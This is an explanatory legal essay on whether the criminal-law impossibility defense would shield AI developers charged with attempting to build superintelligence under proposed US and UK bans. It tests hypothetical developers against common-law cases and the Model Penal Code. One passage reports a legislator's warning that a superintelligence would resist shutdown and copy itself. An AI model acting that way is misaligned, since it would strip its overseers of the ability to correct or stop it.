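# The impossibility defense for developers whose methods could not produce superintelligence

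## Attempted crimes and the developer whose method cannot work

In criminal law, the impossibility defense is the argument that a defendant is not guilty of attempting a crime because the attempt could never have succeeded. A standard example is the pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket. An AI developer charged with attempting to build a superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains, might likewise argue that its methods could not have produced one.

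Two bills have made this a practical question. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill to ban the development of superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who attempt to violate the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a UK bill with the same aim that month, and a published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, thought neither bill was likely to become law.

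### Intention and conduct

An attempt is the crime of trying to commit another crime, which is called the completed offense. CALI's *Chapter Eight*, from a criminal law casebook, gives the example of someone who plans a bank robbery and drives to the bank with masks and guns, but the security guards keep him out. He is not guilty of bank robbery because he has taken no money, but he may well be guilty of attempted bank robbery.

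Under US federal law, an attempt requires the intent to commit the underlying offense and a substantial step toward committing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Attempt* (2025). The step must go beyond mere preparation and confirm the intent.

Neither intent nor conduct is enough alone. Someone who daydreams about robbing a bank has done nothing yet, and the conduct requirement exists largely to keep courts from punishing thoughts, which CALI describes as a recurring worry about this family of crimes. Someone who walks past the bank with a mask and a toy gun on the way to a costume party may look just like a robber but is not attempting a robbery. How far the conduct must go has long been disputed and remains unsettled, but this does not matter much here because the developers described below have all gone far enough on any plausible test.

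An attempt requires intent to commit the completed offense. Courts often call this "specific intent", which usually means that the defendant's purpose was to commit the offense. A laboratory that wants a better coding assistant, and does not expect to produce anything more, does not intend to build a superintelligence, however much it spends.

A person can be convicted of an attempt that achieved nothing, as the case of Roy Mandujano shows. In March 1973 an undercover police officer in a San Antonio bar asked Mandujano for an ounce of heroin. Mandujano had none available. He took $650 from the officer, left to see a man he described as a good contact, came back about an hour later without having found him, and returned the money. A jury convicted him of attempting to distribute heroin, and he received a fifteen-year sentence. On appeal Mandujano argued that nobody can attempt to distribute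 heroin he does not possess, and that he had only been preparing. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1974. The jury had not accepted that his phone calls that afternoon were a search for a supplier, so the conviction rested on his taking the money, which the judges held could count as a substantial step toward the crime. Prosecutors never proved that the contact existed or had any heroin to sell. The judges wrote that such proof would have strengthened the case but "was not essential".

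### Why the law does not wait for success

Two common reasons for punishing failed attempts at crime are prevention and blame. On prevention, Justice Mosk of the California Supreme Court wrote in 1983, in a passage CALI reprints, that attempt law would have little function if nobody could use it "until the trigger was pulled, the blow struck, or the money seized". As for blame, a gunman who misses has made the same choice as one who hits, and may have missed only because of a gust of wind.

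The two reasons for punishing an attempt, the danger the person posed and the choice to commit the crime, usually support the same result. The bank robber was dangerous until the guards stopped him, and he had also decided to rob. The reasons can support different results when a developer's method could never work. There may have been no superintelligence for the police to prevent, but the developer still chose to try to build one. Much of the disagreement about impossibility is over which reason justifies punishment.

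Failure also determines which charge a prosecutor can bring. Doyle (2011), in *Attempt*, an earlier and shorter version of the Congressional Research Service overview, sets out how the two charges fit together in federal law. A prosecutor does not need to show that the defendant completed the crime in order to prove an attempt, and a defendant cannot escape an attempt charge by pointing out that the crime was in fact completed. But a court may not convict the same person of both. So if a laboratory did produce a superintelligence, the natural charge would be the completed offense. If the project fails, there is no superintelligence and no completed offense, and attempt is the main charge left. (Prosecutors might also charge a laboratory's staff with conspiracy, roughly the crime of agreeing with others to commit an offense, but that would not reach an amateur working alone.)

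In most federal cases, an attempt carries the same penalties as the completed offense, according to Doyle. Some states are more lenient. The South Dakota statute that CALI reprints, for example, caps the sentence for an attempt at half the maximum for the underlying crime, unless another provision applies.

Under a ban on superintelligence, attempt charges would probably matter more than they do for most crimes. There are no completed offenses to prosecute yet, since superintelligence was still "theoretical AI" in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A prosecution after someone succeeds might also come too late. The sponsor of the UK bill, writing for PoliticsHome, warned that nobody would control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods", and that it would resist shutdown and copy itself.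 If that is right, supporters of a ban need a charge that prosecutors can bring before anyone succeeds, and some of the people charged may have projects that could never have succeeded.

### The model offense

The two bills define superintelligence in different ways and surround the ban with other rules, so it is easier to begin with a simpler law. Suppose a legislature passes a statute with two parts:

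- Developing an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains is a crime.
- Attempting to develop such a system is also a crime.

The second part of the model offense, which covers attempts, matters most in a federal ban. Most US states have a general attempt statute, which makes it a crime to attempt any other crime, so in many places the second part would be redundant. Federal law has no such statute. The Ninth Circuit's *Attempt*, a commentary on jury instructions from the federal appeals court for the western states, quotes a 1983 decision holding that a defendant can be guilty of attempting a federal offense only if the statute defining that offense expressly prohibits attempts. A federal ban without the second part would therefore not cover a developer who tried and failed, unless some other provision did.

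To prove the completed offense, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer had produced a system that outperforms people in nearly all domains. A system that surpassed every living mathematician but could not do routine office work would not qualify. The model offense does not limit computing power or list forbidden techniques. Liability depends only on the system the developer produced or, for an attempt, was trying to produce.

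### Current methods and scaling

Two of the four developers below use current methods, meaning that they train large neural networks on data and by reinforcement learning, and improve them with more computing power.

A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, many billions of them in today's leading systems. Training on data means repeatedly showing the network examples, comparing its output with the right answer, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the right answer is the next word or word fragment in a piece of text. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program, and receives a score. Training then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

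Scaling means using the same basic method with more of everything, mainly a bigger network, more data and more computing power. A developer who relies on scaling is betting that the method is already good enough and that only the quantities fall short.

The US bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An operation is a single step of arithmetic. A laptop that performed a trillion operations a second would need about 300,000 years to perform that many.

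### Four developers

To see whether impossibility would help a defendant, suppose that prosecutors charge four developers with attempting the model offense and that none of them could have succeeded. This assumption favors the defendants, because in a real trial experts would argue about whether the method could have worked, and the court might never find out. It also sets aside the possibility that worries the UK bill's sponsor, that something close to today's methods does lead to superintelligence.

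Developer A is a large laboratory whose leaders expect to reach superintelligence by scaling current methods. They have said so to investors and staff, built the data centers, and started the training run. They are mistaken, and the run produces a capable but ordinary model.

Developer B uses the same equipment and recipe as A and gets the same disappointing model, but B's leaders approved the run even though they put the chance of reaching superintelligence at 5%. An inspector visiting both data centers could not tell A from B, because the developers differ only in what their leaders believe. B's leaders are also not obviously wrong about anything, since they thought the project would very probably fail, and it did.

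Developer C is an amateur who runs a small chatbot on a laptop. C has written a prompt, which is the text a user types to a chatbot, and sincerely believes that entering it will turn the chatbot into a superintelligence. C enters the prompt. A prompt affects what the chatbot writes next but doesn't change the network's billions of numbers, so nobody who understood the system would expect much to happen. Still, C wanted a superintelligence as much as A did, and C has completed every step of the plan, unlike a laboratory halfway through a training run.

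Developer D secretly builds a lesser system, say a program that reads medical scans better than radiologists do and has no other abilities. D believes this is a crime, wrongly thinking that the ban covers any AI that beats human experts at anything. The program works perfectly, so D is mistaken only about the law, whereas A and C were mistaken about the technology.

### Three senses of "could not succeed"

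The stipulation that none of the four could succeed has three possible meanings when a project aims at superintelligence.

Saying that a method "cannot work" could mean that this run was too small, and that the method would work with, say, a hundred times more computing power than the developer used. Similarly, a rocket with too little fuel fails to reach orbit, but a better-funded launch next year might get there.

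Saying that a method cannot produce superintelligence could mean that it fails at any scale. A balloon cannot reach orbit however large it is, because it floats on air and the air runs out. If current methods are like this, further scaling will produce better and better models, but none will exceed people in nearly all domains. Someone else might still build a superintelligence by a different method.

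Or it could mean that no method works. On this view, AI that exceeds human performance in nearly all domains is like a spacecraft that travels faster than light, which accepted physics rules out for every design. Nobody could then commit the crime in the first part of the model offense, so only the ban on attempts could ever lead to a conviction.

If no method can produce superintelligence, this developer's method fails at any scale, and this run was bound to fail. But a developer who shows only that the run was too small has not shown that the method would fail at a larger scale, and may invite the reply that the next run would have been big enough.

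The three claims also need very different evidence. A developer might support the first by measuring how performance improved with computing power and showing how far short the run would have fallen. The second covers every larger run that nobody has yet tried. To establish the third, a developer would have to rule out methods that nobody has yet invented, and it is hard to see what a court could accept as proof of that. The run's failure does not help to choose between the claims, because training would end with an ordinary model if any of them were true.

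Any of the three explanations could be true for A and B. Fewer of them fit C, because no prompt would turn that chatbot into a superintelligence, even if A's method worked. None of the three describes D, who set out to build a scan reader and built one. D's intended crime could not succeed because the law D meant to break does not exist.

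## Factual and legal impossibility

Under the common law, the rules that English and American judges developed case by case, factual impossibility was no defense to a charge of attempt, but legal impossibility was. Dressler's textbook section *Defense* describes this rule as "easy to state, but not always easy to apply". Judges disagreed for more than a century about which cases belonged in which category.

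Factual impossibility means that the attempt could not succeed because of a fact the defendant did not know, such as that the pocket was empty or the poison was too weak. If the facts had been as the defendant believed, the defendant would have completed the crime.

The term "legal impossibility" covers two situations that have little in common, and Dressler gives them separate names. In pure legal impossibility, the defendant does everything he intended, but no law forbids it. *Criminal Attempts*, a set of philosophy course notes from Pomona College, gives the example of someone who goes dancing while wrongly believing that dancing is illegal. In hybrid legal impossibility, the defendant is mistaken about a fact that the definition of the crime requires. For example, a man might buy a watch that he believes is stolen when the seller actually owns it. He understands the law and is mistaken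 only about who owns the watch. At common law, either kind could be a defense, and courts often failed to distinguish them.

### Empty pockets, weak poison and an unloaded gun

Even the rule on factual impossibility took time to settle. In *R v Collins* (1864), five English judges held that a pickpocket who reached into a woman's pocket had not attempted to steal if the pocket was empty. Chief Justice Cockburn reasoned that an act is an attempt only if the defendant would have completed the crime without interruption, and nobody can steal from an empty pocket. A later Chief Justice, Lord Coleridge, declared in 1889 that *Collins* was "no longer law" and repeated this in 1892 in *R v Ring*, another pickpocket case. In the House of Lords' decision in *Haughton v Smith* (1973), Lord Hailsham remarked that Coleridge was even more emphatic the second time but gave even fewer reasons.

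New York's highest court rejected the *Collins* rule in 1890. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Moran*, a police officer in a crowded Manhattan market saw Moran put his hand into a woman's pocket and take it out empty. The officer arrested him, but the woman disappeared into the crowd, so she could not testify about what had been in her pocket. The court still upheld Moran's conviction for attempted grand larceny. Chief Judge Ruger wrote that guilt depended on the defendant's state of mind and conduct. Under *Collins*, the prosecution in a superintelligence case would have to prove that the developer's method could have worked, which is much harder to establish than what was in a pocket.

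The weak poison example comes from *R v White*, an English case of 1910. White put cyanide in a woman's drink, but the concentration was too low to kill her, according to the case summary *Rex v White*. *White (1910)*, a textbook abstract, explains that she died of a heart attack, so White was not guilty of murder. The judges upheld his conviction for attempted murder because they thought he had probably believed the dose was large enough. They added that if he had instead planned to kill her slowly with a series of small doses, he was guilty of the attempt as soon as he gave her the first one.

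In *State v. Damms* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 1960), the defendant chased his wife at a restaurant, pointed a pistol at her head and pulled the trigger. The pistol was empty, and the clip and cartridges were under the seat of his car. He told sheriff's officers that day that he had thought it was loaded, but at trial he said he had known it was not. The jury believed his first account, even though the pistol had a large, obvious hole in the butt where the clip should have been.

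The court upheld Damms's conviction for attempted murder, reasoning that "impossibility not apparent to the actor should not absolve him". Wisconsin's statute required proof that the defendant would have committed the crime had another person or "some other extraneous factor" not intervened, and the majority counted the missing cartridges as such a factor. Justice Dieterich dissented, arguing that an extraneous factor has to come from outside the defendant and that loading the gun was up to Damms.

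A developer could use Dieterich's argument, since a developer chooses its own training method. But the majority in *Damms* rejected this argument, and under it, criminals who prepare badly would be acquitted while those who prepare well but are unlucky would be convicted.

### Stolen goods that were no longer stolen

Unlike the pickpocket, the poisoner and the gunman, defendants who successfully argued legal impossibility had often obtained what they wanted.

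Samuel Jaffe had repeatedly bought cloth that an employee stole from a New York dry goods firm. In 1902 the employee took a roll of Italian cloth for Jaffe and left it in another store, but his employers discovered the thefts before he could deliver it. They recovered the roll and arranged with the police for the employee to deliver it. Jaffe paid about half its value, and the police arrested him.

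A trial court convicted Jaffe of attempting to receive stolen property, and an intermediate court upheld the conviction, relying mainly on the pickpocket cases. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed it in *People v Jaffe* (1906). The cloth was no longer stolen once its owners got it back. The crime required the buyer to know that the goods were stolen, and nobody can know something that is not true. The judges reasoned that a pickpocket who carries out his plan commits a crime, whereas Jaffe's purchase was legal even when complete. They compared him to a young man who votes believing he is twenty, and therefore too young, when he is over twenty-one.

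The leading federal case concerned letters that Philip Berrigan, a Catholic priest in Lewisburg federal prison, exchanged with Elizabeth McAlister, a nun, through a courier. It was a crime to send anything into or out of the prison without the warden's knowledge and consent. But the courier was an informer, and prison officials knew in advance about six of the seven letters in the case.

A jury convicted the two of attempted smuggling for those six letters. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, treated this as legal impossibility in *United States of America v. Philip Berrigan* (1973). The warden's ignorance was an attendant circumstance, meaning a fact, other than the defendant's conduct and its result, that must exist for the crime to be complete. The government could not prove that the warden was ignorant, because he knew about the letters. The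 judges acknowledged that they could have upheld the convictions if intent were the only test. But federal criminal law is purely statutory, and Congress had not removed the defense by statute. The Department of Justice's *Prison Offenses*, part of a manual for prosecutors, notes that not every federal appeals court accepted this analysis.

In *Haughton v Smith*, police stopped an overloaded van carrying stolen corned beef south from Liverpool, hid two officers in the back, put a third in disguise next to the driver, and let the van continue. Roger Smith met it at a motorway service area and directed it on to London. Prosecutors conceded, perhaps unnecessarily, that the beef had ceased to be stolen goods once the police had custody of it, so they charged Smith with attempting to handle stolen goods. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled unanimously that he had not committed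 an attempt, because Parliament had banned handling stolen goods and the beef was no longer stolen. Lord Reid objected that the prosecution's theory "confuses attempt with intent".

Several of the judges went further and defended *Collins*. Hailsham left the point undecided but thought the reasoning in *Collins* sound, and Viscount Dilhorne said it made no difference whether the impossibility was physical or legal. English law therefore gave defendants a much wider defense than American law did, until Parliament replaced it by statute.

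### Two descriptions of one purchase

The *Jaffe* judges distinguished Jaffe from a pickpocket by asking whether what he set out to do would have been a crime if completed. The answer depends on how one describes his aim. If he meant to buy that particular roll of cloth, he succeeded and the purchase was legal, but if he meant to buy stolen cloth, he failed because of a fact he did not know, like the pickpocket.

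The pickpocket's lawyer can use the same trick, arguing that the pickpocket set out to put his hand into that pocket and did so, and that this was not theft because the pocket was empty. In *Once More unto the Breach*, Hasnas (2002) applies it to a wife who means to put arsenic in her husband's coffee but puts in sugar by mistake. Her act can be described either as the completed legal act of sweetening coffee or as a failed murder. Hasnas defends the old rule, but he concedes that the courts' definitions of factual and legal impossibility overlap.

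Courts reached opposite results on similar facts. In *People v. Rojas* (1961), the defendants had received stolen conduit that the police had already recovered. They relied on *Jaffe*, but the Supreme Court of California held them guilty of an attempt. Hailsham disagreed with *Rojas* and preferred *Jaffe*.

Hasnas lists shooting a man who is already dead among the factually impossible attempts for which courts have upheld convictions. But Reid thought it would be asinine to convict a man of attempted murder for stabbing a corpse that he mistook for his sleeping enemy. Yeager (2018), in *Decoding the Impossibility Defense*, discusses a Missouri case in which a man shot a decoy that conservation agents had made by stuffing the hide of a dead doe. An appeals court reversed his conviction because shooting a stuffed deer is legal, but the court could just as easily have said that he had tried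 to shoot a live animal and failed.

The word "impossible" is also difficult because it can describe any failed attempt. Suppose a gunman misses because of a gust of wind. Given the wind, his aim and the rifle, the bullet was always going to miss, so the killing was impossible in the same sense as a theft from an empty pocket. In a 1967 decision later quoted in *Boyles v. State*, a Wisconsin court wrote that "all attempts to commit crimes are failures to do so", and Yeager notes that some scholars have concluded that in hindsight every attempt was impossible.

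A court can call a failed attempt possible only by ignoring some of the facts, such as the wind, and imagining the attempt without them. But the common-law definitions do not specify which facts to ignore. The theft becomes possible if the court ignores the fact that the pocket was empty, and Jaffe's crime becomes possible if it ignores the fact that the owners had recovered the cloth.

By the 1960s many judges were frustrated with the law of impossibility. Hasnas quotes a military appeals court that in 1962 called the subject a "morass of confusion" and "a source of utter frustration". He thinks earlier judges had drawn a sensible distinction but explained it badly. They separated facts that determine whether the defendant gets the result, such as whether a gun is loaded, from facts that determine only whether the result is illegal, such as whether cloth is stolen. According to Hasnas, the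 common law allowed a defense only for mistakes about the second kind of fact and, in rare cases, for mistakes about the law itself.

His account suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether the defendant would change the plan if told the truth. A killer who learned that the gun was empty would load it, while a buyer who learned that the cloth was not stolen would still buy it. The test fits most of the cases well, but *Berrigan* is awkward because two of the letters discussed a plan to kidnap Henry Kissinger, then a presidential adviser, and their writers would surely not have sent them if they had known that the prison authorities were watching.

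### Lady Eldon's lace and the two hunters

Teachers of criminal law use two invented cases to test the distinction. In the first, which Yeager traces to a 1912 edition of the treatise *Wharton's Criminal Law*, Lady Eldon smuggles lace into England from the Continent. She believes it is French lace, which is contraband, but it is English lace, which anyone may bring in.

Lady Eldon understands the law but is mistaken about a fact that the offense requires, so this is hybrid legal impossibility, as in the case of Jaffe's cloth. The *Jaffe* judges would presumably have acquitted her. Kadish and Schulhofer, whose textbook discussion the Pomona College notes summarize, would convict her, because what she set out to do would have been a crime if her belief had been correct. They also classify her case differently, as factual impossibility.

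Now suppose the lace is French and Lady Eldon knows it, but the government has taken French lace off the list of banned goods without her noticing. Her only mistake is about the law, so this is a case of pure legal impossibility, and Kadish and Schulhofer would acquit her too.

The second invented case compares two such mistakes. Mr. Fact and Mr. Law both hunt on October 15, two weeks into the season, and both think they are breaking the law. Mr. Fact knows that the season opens on October 1, but he has looked at the wrong page of his calendar and thinks it is still September. Mr. Law knows the date but thinks the season opens on November 1. If a mistake of fact is no defense to an attempt charge but a mistake of law is, Mr. Fact is guilty of an attempt and Mr. Law is innocent. Yet they did the same thing on the same day and were equally willing to break the law, so it can seem arbitrary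 to punish only one of them.

The usual answer is that Mr. Law has attempted an imaginary crime, one that exists only in his mistaken view of the law. Punishing him would violate the principle of legality, which allows the state to punish people only under a law that existed when they acted. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Hasnas quotes, argued that if the legislature has chosen not to forbid the completed act, attempting it must be innocent too. Otherwise the criminal law would vary with each person's misunderstanding of it, and a legislature's decision to leave something legal would protect only the people who knew about it.

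A prosecutor would also struggle to write a charge against Mr. Law, because attempting to hunt on October 15 is not an offense, while attempting to hunt in September, as Mr. Fact did, is. Hasnas thinks the real reason for acquitting Mr. Law is that he does not intend to do anything that is a crime, and so lacks the intent that an attempt requires. The two explanations lead to the same verdict, and neither depends on Mr. Law being a better person than Mr. Fact.

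Imaginary crimes almost never reach a court. Hasnas knows of probably only one reported case, *Wilson v. State* (1905), in which a Mississippi man altered the numerals on a check, believing this was forgery. Forgery required changing a material part of the document, and the numerals were not material. An appeals court reversed his conviction for attempted forgery.

### Doses, methods and scale

Developer A, the large laboratory that expected to reach superintelligence by scaling, is a case of factual impossibility. A failed to get the result it wanted because of a fact about its method that it did not know. A's leaders told investors and staff that they were trying to build a superintelligence, and they would not be relieved to learn that they had failed. This counts against any argument, modeled on Jaffe, that A intended only to run certain software on certain chips, which it did and which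 is legal. The ordinary American common-law rule therefore gives A no defense.

If the run was simply too small, *White* is a very close match. White used the right substance but too little of it, and A likewise used too little computing power.

*White* could also apply to a laboratory whose leaders know that this year's run is too small but intend it as one of a series of steps that will end in a superintelligence. They would be in the position of the poisoner who gives the first of several small doses. However, the *Rex v White* summary quotes the judge as adding that merely buying the poison would not be enough, and merely buying chips probably wouldn't be either.

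The comparison with White is weaker if current methods could not produce superintelligence at any scale. White could have killed with more cyanide, but no amount of a harmless powder would have been fatal. Hailsham asked what the position would be if the glass had contained pure water that the defendant believed was cyanide, and he left the question open.

American courts have been less hesitant to reject the defense. In the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. James Edward Clark* (2011), Clark gave an informant what he believed were the chemicals needed to make methamphetamine, then argued that the substance could never have become methamphetamine. The Third Circuit, which had also decided *Berrigan*, answered in one sentence that impossibility is not a defense to attempt, citing its own *United States v. Everett* (1983), a case about a fake drug ingredient. *Clark* is weak authority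 because the opinion is nonprecedential and the court reviewed only for plain error. Still, it is about as close as a drug case could come to a training method that fails at any scale, because if Clark was right about the substance, more of it presumably would not have helped.

The wife who put sugar in the coffee would have succeeded if she had picked up the right jar. A's leaders used the equipment they meant to use but were wrong about what it could do, which is more like believing that sugar is poisonous. Both cases fit the common-law definition of factual impossibility, because an unknown fact prevented the crime. The difference starts to matter when the belief is absurd, as with Developer C's faith in a chatbot prompt. C's failure is also factual under the definitions used here, though some writers would excuse an attempt by such hopeless means.

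A would have had its best chance in England just after *Haughton v Smith*. Hailsham adopted a classification by Turner, a New Zealand judge, which separates a criminal who fails through "insufficient means" from one whose crime is impossible "whatever means be adopted". A burglar whose crowbar is too weak for the window has insufficient means. A thief who enters a room to steal a ring that its owner has already taken to the bank cannot steal it by any means. Hailsham thought the burglar was guilty of an attempt and the thief was not. Reid would also have convicted a man with inadequate tools, because better equipment would have let him commit the crime.

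Under this scheme, A is like the burglar if the run was too small. A is probably still like the burglar if current methods fail at any scale but some other method would work, because A could then have committed the crime with better means. Hailsham's glass of water makes this less certain, because he hesitated over that case even though real cyanide would have worked. A is clearly like the thief looking for the missing ring only if no method can produce superintelligence. So even under a rule this generous, A could be confident of an acquittal only by establishing the hardest claim to prove.

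In the New York case *Moran*, Chief Judge Ruger pointed out that many people had tried to reach the North Pole, though none had yet succeeded, and that many had struggled with perpetual motion without success, "possibly from the fact of its non-existence". He asked whether anyone could say that they had not made the attempt. Physics rules out perpetual motion, just as it rules out a faster-than-light spacecraft. If Ruger was right, a developer can attempt to build a superintelligence even if nobody will ever build one.

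All of this applies equally to Developer B, whose identical run failed for the same reason. B's better argument is about intent.

### Developer D's two possible mistakes

Developer D, who built the medical scan reader believing the ban covered it, is in the same position as Mr. Law. D could only be charged with attempting to build a scan reader, which is not a crime. The principle of legality protects D even though D meant to break the law and hid the work. Most jurisdictions no longer recognize hybrid legal impossibility as a defense, but Dressler expects defendants like D would still go free.

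Suppose instead that D understands the ban and sets out to violate it. The program is brilliant at reading scans, and D becomes convinced that it would do equally well at law, engineering and nearly everything else, but it can only read scans. D believes that the crime is complete, but the system lacks the general ability that the definition of the crime requires. This is hybrid legal impossibility. Like Jaffe, D can argue that nobody can develop a superintelligence by developing this program, whatever D believed about it. A court that followed *Rojas* would answer that D tried to build a superintelligence and failed.

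This second version of D is awkwardly close to A. Suppose A's leaders misread the test results at the end of their run. During the run they were wrong about whether their method would work, which is factual impossibility. Now they are wrong about whether the finished model is a superintelligence, which looks like hybrid impossibility. The misreading would give A's lawyers a new argument at common law, even though nothing else about the model or A's conduct has changed.

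Hasnas's distinction would probably avoid this result. When the crime is *developing* a superintelligence, the system's ability is the result the defendant wants, so a mistake about it would be factual in both cases. The hybrid label fits better if the crime is buying or possessing a superintelligence. Someone who buys an ordinary model believing it is a superintelligence gets the model and is wrong only about what it is, as Jaffe was about the cloth.

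D's two mistakes can also be hard to tell apart, because "nearly all domains" is imprecise. Suppose D's system outperforms people in 60 of the 100 domains D tested, and D thinks this is enough to violate the ban. If 60 is not enough, D is wrong about the statute and has attempted an imaginary crime. But if faulty tests led D to believe that the system outperformed people in 99 domains, D is wrong about the system. To tell which mistake D made, a court would have to find out both how D read the statute and what D thought the system could do, and D may never have distinguished the two.

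## How modern codes removed the defense

At common law, a judge had to decide what kind of impossibility had stopped the defendant. Most legislatures eventually dropped that distinction. Under most modern codes, the court decides whether the defendant would have been committing a crime, or would have taken a substantial step toward one, if the facts had been as the defendant believed. The pickpocket believed the pocket held a wallet, and Jaffe believed the cloth was stolen, so both are guilty of attempt.

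The most influential version of this rule is in the Model Penal Code, a set of model statutes that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved in 1962. The Code has no legal force itself, but according to the Congressional Research Service, a majority of states use its approach to attempts as a guide, often with changes. Its drafters thought courts had been acquitting people who plainly deserved conviction. Levy, in *It's Not Too Difficult* (2014), quotes their comment that such a defendant "went as far as he could" to carry out his purpose and so had shown that he was dangerous. This is the subjectivist view, that courts should judge an attempt by what the defendant intended and believed.

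### The three limbs of section 5.01(1)

Section 5.01(1) of the Code describes three ways to commit an attempt. In each, the defendant must also have the kind of culpability that the completed offense requires.

Limb (a) covers someone who purposely does something that would be the crime "if the attendant circumstances were as he believes them to be". Jaffe bought a roll of cloth that he believed was stolen. If it had been, he would have committed the crime of receiving stolen property, so he is guilty of an attempt under limb (a). So is Lady Eldon, who brought in English lace believing it was French. Limb (a) therefore removes the defense of hybrid legal impossibility.

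Limb (b) applies when the crime requires a particular result, such as a death. It covers someone who acts with the purpose of causing that result, or believing that the act will cause it, "without further conduct on his part". The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017), a draft proposal, gives the example of a person who lights the fuse of a bomb that turns out not to work. The bomb's defect makes the crime factually impossible, which is no defense.

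Limb (c) covers a person who has not finished carrying out his plan. He is guilty if he has taken a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the court judges the step "under the circumstances as he believes them to be". The same draft describes a man who loads a shotgun with defective ammunition and goes looking for his victim, but the police arrest him before he fires. He is guilty even though he would have failed without the arrest.

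The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission argues that the first two limbs are unnecessary, because anyone who believes he has finished the crime has also taken a substantial step toward it. Few legislatures copied them. The commission's draft cites a count by legal scholar Michael Cahill, who found a version of limb (a) in eleven states and of limb (b) in three.

Pure legal impossibility is still a defense. The court applies the real law to the facts as the defendant believed them to be. Developer D set out to build a medical scan reader and built one, which is legal, so D has not attempted a crime. Under the drafters' commentary, a defendant whose intended result is not a crime is not guilty "even though he firmly believes that his goal is criminal", although the Code's text alone could be read more harshly.

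Levy thinks the Code and the states that followed it went too far. He agrees with abolishing the defense of factual impossibility, but he wants to keep legal impossibility, which he divides into believing in a law that does not exist and misreading one that does. He thinks misreading is probably much more common. D made this second mistake, since the ban on superintelligence is real but does not cover scan readers. However, a court that followed the drafters' commentary would still acquit D.

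### Developer A in the middle of a training run

Suppose the police arrive at Developer A's data center halfway through the run. Limb (c) fits best because A's staff still have to keep the run going when hardware fails, apply reinforcement learning to the resulting model, and test it.

A court would start with intention. A's leaders want to produce a system that exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, and they have told investors and staff so. The court would then assume, as A's leaders believe, that the method works and the run is big enough. Under that assumption, starting the run is a substantial step toward developing a superintelligence. The court can therefore find A guilty of the attempt without knowing what the method could really produce.

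A substantial step must also strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. A large training run is weak corroboration by itself, because Developer B's run looks the same and B's leaders expected to fail. (Whether someone with B's doubts intends the crime is a separate question.) But a court applying the Code can consider other evidence, including confessions, as long as the conduct is not wholly equivocal. A's statements to investors would probably be enough.

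The other limbs could apply later. If the last stage of training is automatic, and A's staff expect it to produce a superintelligence with no more work from them, limb (b) applies as soon as they start it. Limb (a) might apply if, after the run ends, A's leaders misread the tests and think they have succeeded. That misreading gave A's lawyers a new argument at common law, because it made the case look like hybrid impossibility, but it makes no difference to guilt under the Code.

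### Whether a theory of intelligence is a "circumstance"

A's lawyers could still argue from the Code's wording that "circumstances" are particular facts about a situation, such as whether a gun is loaded, and that A is right about all of these. A knows how many chips it has, what data it is using and what its software does. Its mistake is a more general one about what this kind of training can produce, like that of someone who stirs sugar into a drink believing that sugar is deadly. If the court replaces only the particular facts with what A's leaders believed, nothing changes, and the run still produces an ordinary model.

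The Code does not define "circumstances", and the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission considers the word ambiguous. In limb (a), "attendant circumstances" might mean only the facts that the definition of the crime requires, such as whether goods are stolen. The phrase in limb (c) seems much broader, though how broad is unclear. The draft quotes the legal scholar Peter Westen, who reads it as including the conduct and results that a crime requires, and adds that it presumably covers facts such as whether a weapon works. In vLex's *§ 27.07 Defense*, a section of Dressler's treatise, Dressler uses the unloaded gun as an example of using the wrong means, and writes that this crime would have succeeded if the circumstances had been as the defendant believed. That usage treats whether the means will work as a circumstance.

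Limb (b) avoids the problem because it does not mention circumstances. It requires only that the defendant act with the purpose of causing the result or in the belief that the act will cause it. The person with the sugar has both the purpose and the belief, despite being wrong about the chemistry.

The drafters' discussion of black magic is better evidence of what they meant. Someone who tries to kill with a curse is usually right about the particular facts, such as who the victim is, but wrong about how the world works. A definition of attempt that disregarded false beliefs about how the world works would already exclude the curse, but the drafters wrote that their approach was "to eliminate the defense of impossibility in all situations", and they left extreme cases to a separate sentencing provision, section 5.05(2). If a false belief about magic can support an attempt charge, so should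 a developer's false belief about neural networks.

The line between particular and general mistakes is also hard to draw. White, the poisoner, may have misjudged how much cyanide was in the glass, a particular fact, or how much it takes to kill a person, a general one. It would be odd if his guilt depended on which mistake he made. Similarly, A's leaders hold a general theory about scaling and a particular belief that this run will produce a superintelligence.

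A's lawyers could fall back on the rule that courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. That argument would probably fail under a statute copied from the Code, given what the Code's drafters wrote about magic.

### The states and *People v. Thousand*

In 2002 Hasnas wrote that 37 states had explicitly eliminated the impossibility defense, but his footnote lists 38. Of those, 31 eliminated it by statute and seven by court decision. New York, whose highest court acquitted Jaffe, eliminated it by statute.

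The wording of these statutes varies. Some, like Hawaii's in the State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt*, use the Code's language about circumstances as the person believes them to be. Minnesota's, which the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission reprints, also covers crimes that were impossible because of "the means employed", so A's argument about the word "circumstances" would not apply there. Minnesota makes an exception for impossibility that would be clearly evident to a person of normal understanding, but that is more likely to help Developer C, with the chatbot prompt, than a large laboratory.

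Hasnas's list omits Michigan, although the state's Supreme Court had rejected the defense a year earlier in *People v. Thousand* (2001), which CALI's *Inchoate Offenses* reprints. Christopher Thousand sent an obscene photograph over the internet to "Bekka", who he thought was a fourteen-year-old girl but was actually a sheriff's deputy named William Liczbinski. Two lower courts threw out the charge of attempting to distribute obscene material to a minor because the recipient was an adult.

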